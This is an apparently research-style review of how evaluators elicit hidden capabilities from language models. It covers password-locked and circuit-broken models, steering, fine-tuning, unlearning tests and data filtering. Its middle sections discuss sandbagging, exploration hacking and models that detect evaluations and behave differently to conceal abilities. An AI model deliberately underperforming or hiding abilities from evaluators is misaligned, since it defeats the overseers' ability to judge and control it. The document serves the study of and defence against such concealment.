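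That seems right for the string functions. The 25 functions can form nearly ten million chains of five, far too many for the model to have a separate sub-model for each. Training strengthened one procedure for working through a chain, which the model could then apply to chains it had never seen. The test scores would look identical whether training taught the model this procedure or elicited one it already had but that the first stage of fine-tuning had suppressed.

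Elicitation alone can make a long solution reachable. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the model already makes the right move 90% of the time at each step. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. Training only made the model more reliable at steps it already usually got right, but that was enough to turn a practically unreachable proof into a routine one.

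There is much less evidence that training produces new kinds of solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model could adapt what it learned to harder versions of the problems and combine skills it had practised separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* found much the same in mathematics.

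These are small models and short training runs by current standards, and AI systems have since gone much further. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies that the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, holds in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The proof was in no training text, so the models can't have recalled it. They also needed no new facts about the world, as was true of self-play in Go.

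Such a proof shows that the output is new, but not which stage of training made it possible. Pretraining may have supplied the techniques. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to combine them, or only made each step more reliable. A long search at the time of answering may then have found the proof. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the base model the same search, tools and computing time as the final system, then repeat the test at checkpoints between the two. Even that might not be enough, because if the base model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the proof, no practical number of attempts could distinguish that chance from zero.

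## What unlocking implies for judging a model's hidden abilities

Developers often need to know that a model can't do something, such as break into a computer network, and their main evidence is a low test score. According to the sixth premise of Gwern's argument, this evidence is weak because a different prompt might have brought out the ability.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows formally that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Behavioural tests therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do, and set an upper bound only if the model performs as well as it can.

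A failed test can still be good evidence without being proof. Its value depends on how often the same test would have succeeded on a model that has the ability. Let q₁ be that success rate, and let q₀ be the rate at which the test wrongly finds the ability in a model that lacks it. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the model has the ability = earlier odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden ability before the test, and the test never gives a false alarm. If q₁ is 95%, a failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If q₁ is 20%, the probability only falls to 44%.

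To estimate q₁, evaluators need a reference model that they know has the ability, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls a positive control. The estimate will be too high if the tested model detects the evaluation and changes its behavior but the reference model does not.

### Four reasons for a low score

A model may fail a test because the prompt leaves the task unclear or because the test also requires an unrelated skill. It may also be hiding the ability being tested, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may lack that ability. Fine-tuning should affect these cases differently.

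| Reason for the low score | Expected effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | A few examples raise the score sharply, and a better prompt does the same without training |
| Unrelated skill required | The score rises as the model learns that skill, and a simpler test shows the ability without training |
| Concealment | A few good demonstrations raise the score, even on questions that they do not cover |
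| Real absence | The score rises slowly as the model studies more material, and facts left out of the training stay unknown |

Several reasons can apply at once, and demands unrelated to the ability being tested seem to affect small models most. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took the idea from developmental psychology. An infant may look towards an object when someone names it, months before being able to say the word, so a test that requires speech would miss what the infant knows.

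Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On number patterns and trick questions, the models had to either write an answer or just give the right option a higher probability than the alternatives. On grammar, Hu and Frank either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences. They tested word prediction in a similar way. Models generally scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was larger for smaller models, although this effect of size was not statistically clear on the trick questions. In saved checkpoints of OLMo 7B, the less demanding tests also revealed abilities earlier in training.

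A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how far a small model lags behind a large one. But choosing an answer is easier than writing one, so if a user needs written answers, part of the gap is a real difference in usefulness.

### Models with a planted ability

Experimenters can use password-locked models to measure how well elicitation works because they know the hidden ability is there. For its programming test, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that it normally imitated the poor programs of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model.

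On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because long answers are more informative and harder to memorise.

Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, often even when each branch had its own password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed well below its hidden ability, however many answers it saw. They note that this weakens evaluations like one Anthropic ran in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

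Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but only when the locked model already produced some good answers. In mathematics, a model that imitated Pythia-1B was right too rarely for the rewards to have much effect. A model could in principle exploit this weakness, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies models that avoid revealing what they can do by underperforming during reinforcement learning.

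#### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a new kind designed to resist elicitation. The new kind is trained with circuit-breaking, which scrambles the model's hidden states on chosen inputs, in this case prompts without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities of both kinds, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods also seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have access to the weights.

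Steering may have failed because of how the researchers applied it. Instead of adding a fixed vector to the hidden state h, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set the position of h along a direction v to the value t\* that it has when the model answers honestly:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t\*v.

In one small Qwen model, this position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting it to zero, a common way to switch off a behaviour, moved it only 29% of the way and did not reliably unlock the model.

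On 11 password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. A direction found with school science questions also worked on questions about hazardous biology. But a direction taken from a model told to underperform had no effect on a model trained to underperform. An evaluator would therefore need some honest answers from a model with the same kind of lock.

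Neither method recovered more than 19% of the hidden performance in the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, although the model still answered almost as well as before when given the password. A model can therefore keep an ability that ordinary fine-tuning does not bring out.

#### Conflicting results from November 2026

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning did much worse on some simple password locks, using the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The paper also introduces a method that adjusts attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. The method looks for heads whose links to related heads weaken when a model underperforms, then trains small adjustments to them. The table shows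 each method's accuracy.

| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked instruct model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

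On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning all the weights. The hidden abilities could still be recovered, since Le and colleagues restored 94% to 99% of the hidden performance in the same two models with their steering method. Fine-tuning probably did worse because it used too few demonstrations. Multiple-choice locks had needed hundreds of examples in the 2024 experiments. The fine-tuning was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs on the base model.

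No method was best in every case. When Niyigaba and colleagues simply told models to underperform, five worked examples lowered Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24% to 16% but raised Qwen3-32B's from 27% to 73%. Full fine-tuning brought the Qwen model to only 64% on average. Evaluators who rely on one method could badly underestimate some models' abilities, so they should try several and report the best result.

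Some of the concealment was easy to spot. When told to underperform, Llama-3.3-70B answered only 6.5% of school science questions correctly, whereas guessing would get about 25%. To score so far below chance, a model must either recognise the right answers and avoid them or give answers that the marking program can't read. A model that concealed its ability more carefully would score close to chance.

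### How far a planted ability resembles a dormant one

Gwern was concerned with abilities that pretraining leaves unused, which nobody has deliberately hidden. The paper on password-locked models lists three reasons why these could be harder to find than deliberately hidden ones.

- A password lock can be a simple rule about the prompt. A natural ability may depend on the context in more complicated ways.
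- The locked models had learned to imitate good answers badly, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. A model with a natural hidden ability may never produce a good answer.
- The researchers had trained the hidden skill to a high level just before locking it. An ability that a model picked up incidentally in pretraining may be much less prominent.

A related concern is that a lock added late might be unusually easy to remove. To test this, researchers trained small networks to apply chains of simple functions, locking some from the start of training and others only after training. Networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small.

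In the mixture formula, a lock gives almost no weight to a sub-model that would otherwise dominate, unless the password is present. A natural ability may never have had much weight, or may exist only as parts the network has not yet combined. The early OLMo-2 checkpoint is a possible example, because a LoRA could make it answer in many languages that no single activation direction could bring out.

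In another respect, natural abilities should be easier to recover, because circuit-breaking is designed to resist elicitation and there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary pretraining to produce a similar defence. A model that deliberately underperforms would be an exception. Le and colleagues leave open whether such underperformance would have the kind of fixed switch their method needs.

Locked models are therefore useful as positive controls. If a procedure can't recover a planted ability, its failure to find a natural one is little evidence that the model lacks it. Recovering the planted ability is only a minimum test, though, because a simple password lock is a fairly easy case.

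### Hidden facts and missing facts

For individual facts, researchers can test for hidden knowledge more directly. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which is called unlearning. A model that stops giving an answer may still store it in its weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with mutual information. If Y is the correct answer to a question, θ the original weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the answer is gone only if

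I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If that fact were truly removed, the model's weights would not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if it had learned 1949 instead.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large network, so Deeb and Roger used a practical test. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. The year of one event gives almost no information about the year of another, so any recovery on the 157 held-out facts must come from what the model still stored.

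One study applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model, once retrained, reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge remained, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned model would score about 70%, which keeps 82% of the original's lead over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still in the model.

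As a control, Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birth years. After retraining on some of these people, a model that had never seen any of them before scored at most 31% on the rest, so the retraining itself taught it almost nothing about the people held out.

The results differed when a model learned the birth years through fine-tuning and then unlearned them. For two of the three methods, the ratio stayed below 35%, not far above chance. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to erase, which is another reason to be careful when using planted knowledge to predict how pretrained knowledge behaves.

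Retraining could also fail to reveal facts that are still stored if the model hid each one through a separate mechanism, because unlocking some would not unlock the rest. Deeb and Roger tried a partial version of this by making a model hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%.

#### Models that never read about the topic

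In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created a case where an ability was absent rather than dormant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of documents from the main training phase and 9% from a shorter final phase, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing topic, more than ten times as much as the existing safeguards tested could withstand. By comparison, one demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model.

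Fine-tuning on unrelated text separated the two cases even more clearly. Training on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the topic, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking in models trained on the full data. Unrelated text can't teach the missing facts, so any recovery after training on it suggests that the model already had them.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to make sure the test measured knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest option scored 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model rated each answer separately. Without such checks, a model might appear to recover facts when it had only learned patterns in how the test was written.

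The filtered models could still use information about the topic when a passage in the prompt contained it. They lacked the facts but had the general skill of reading and applying them. A low score on a closed-book test therefore doesn't show what the same model could do with a search tool.

### Whether a small model can beat a much larger one

Gwern worried that the right prompt could let a model outperform one a hundred times larger. Something similar had already happened in the translation experiment, where the trained 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 outperformed the prompted full model. But the small model had also learned from human sentences, so its lead was not due to elicitation alone. Nobody had given the large model the same training.

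Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer a broader view. They collected scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the best results that developers typically reach after post-training, given the computation used in pretraining. To reduce the influence of outliers, they estimated the score that 98% of comparable models do not exceed. With z as the logarithm of pretraining computation, they fitted

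score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz)),

where y₀, L, a and b are constants for each test. The curve rises with computation and then levels off.

Base models were already close to this boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on difficult mathematics and following instructions. A base model's score is therefore a much better guide to what it knows than to how well it could reason after further training.

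The estimates for models with 13 billion parameters show a similar divide.

| Test | Attainable score, earliest models | Attainable score, latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of MATH | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

A recent small model can easily beat a much larger model from a few years earlier at mathematics, but this does not mean that early small models had the same ability hidden in them. The recent models are different networks, and developers often train them on far more text. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10²² operations to train on 1 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ to train on 15 trillion.

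Zhang and colleagues compared models by computation instead of size and found that the boundary in mathematics had advanced mainly for models with a lot of pretraining, with little sign of a general improvement at the lower end. If models with little pretraining had great mathematical ability that better post-training could unlock, the lower end should have improved too. The estimates can't rule out such hidden ability, since they cover only what developers have tried.

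Gwern's claim is therefore believable for a narrow skill when nobody has tried hard to elicit it from the large model. It is much less believable for broad factual knowledge, where larger models keep a clear advantage after post-training. A fair comparison would put the same effort into eliciting both models' abilities, since the large one may have unused abilities too. Gan and Isola found that helpful changes to the weights become more common as models grow.

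### How developers and evaluators allow for weak elicitation

A developer that releases a model's weights has a particular reason to look for hidden abilities, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make them by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

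The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. Gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models can do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model did not reach the High level even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release the models.

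This is much better evidence of a limit than a low score from the untrained model. The training used OpenAI's own methods and tools, which few outsiders could match at the time. But it showed only what one company could achieve in 2025, and post-training has improved since then. OpenAI also hoped to release the model it was judging.

Other evaluators make similar allowances. *Frontier Lag* (2026) summarises the positions of three organisations that test AI models. Apollo Research has observed that models which fail without tools or examples often succeed with better elicitation. METR found that on some tasks for AI agents, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version. The UK AI Security Institute treats a test result as a snapshot and pays more attention to the trend across models and methods.

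*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound and disclose how they obtained it. It also argues that independent evaluators need the resources to do their own elicitation. For models with open weights, the developer should do this testing before release, because it cannot control the model afterwards.

These precautions are no reason to assume that every model has a dangerous hidden ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 on the gap between tests and real use, and adds that such a gap creates uncertainty but does not prove that a hidden ability exists. In the formula for failed tests, a poor test barely changes the odds that the model has the ability.

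### When a plateau is good evidence of a limit

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a task and the model's score stops rising at 20%. The plateau is evidence about the model's ability only if the training could have raised the score further. If the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the plateau may reflect their quality, as it did with the answers from Llama 7B. In reinforcement learning, the model may have produced no successes to reward. To rule out these explanations, the evaluator needs expert demonstrations or easier problems that the model can sometimes solve.

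The same training should also succeed on positive controls, which are models of similar size in which the ability has been hidden in several ways, preferably including circuit-breaking. If the training recovers the ability in nearly all of them but still stops at 20% on the model under test, that model is much less likely to have a hidden ability.

A single training run is rarely enough to judge a model's hidden abilities. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered its knowledge by trying many more learning rates and training lengths than usual. A plateau is more convincing evidence of a model's limit if prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all stop at about the same level under a wide range of settings.

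A score that jumps after a few examples and then levels off suggests elicitation, in which case 20% may be close to the limit of the existing ability. Excess description length can help distinguish this from slow learning. For facts, a better check is to leave some out of the training data. If the original model and the controls recover the held-out facts but the tested model does not, the tested model probably lacks them.

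Even a well-supported limit on a model's abilities applies only to the amount of training and the tools that the evaluator allowed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked knowledge that was hard to restore even with long fine-tuning, yet they could answer questions on the same topic when given the right page.
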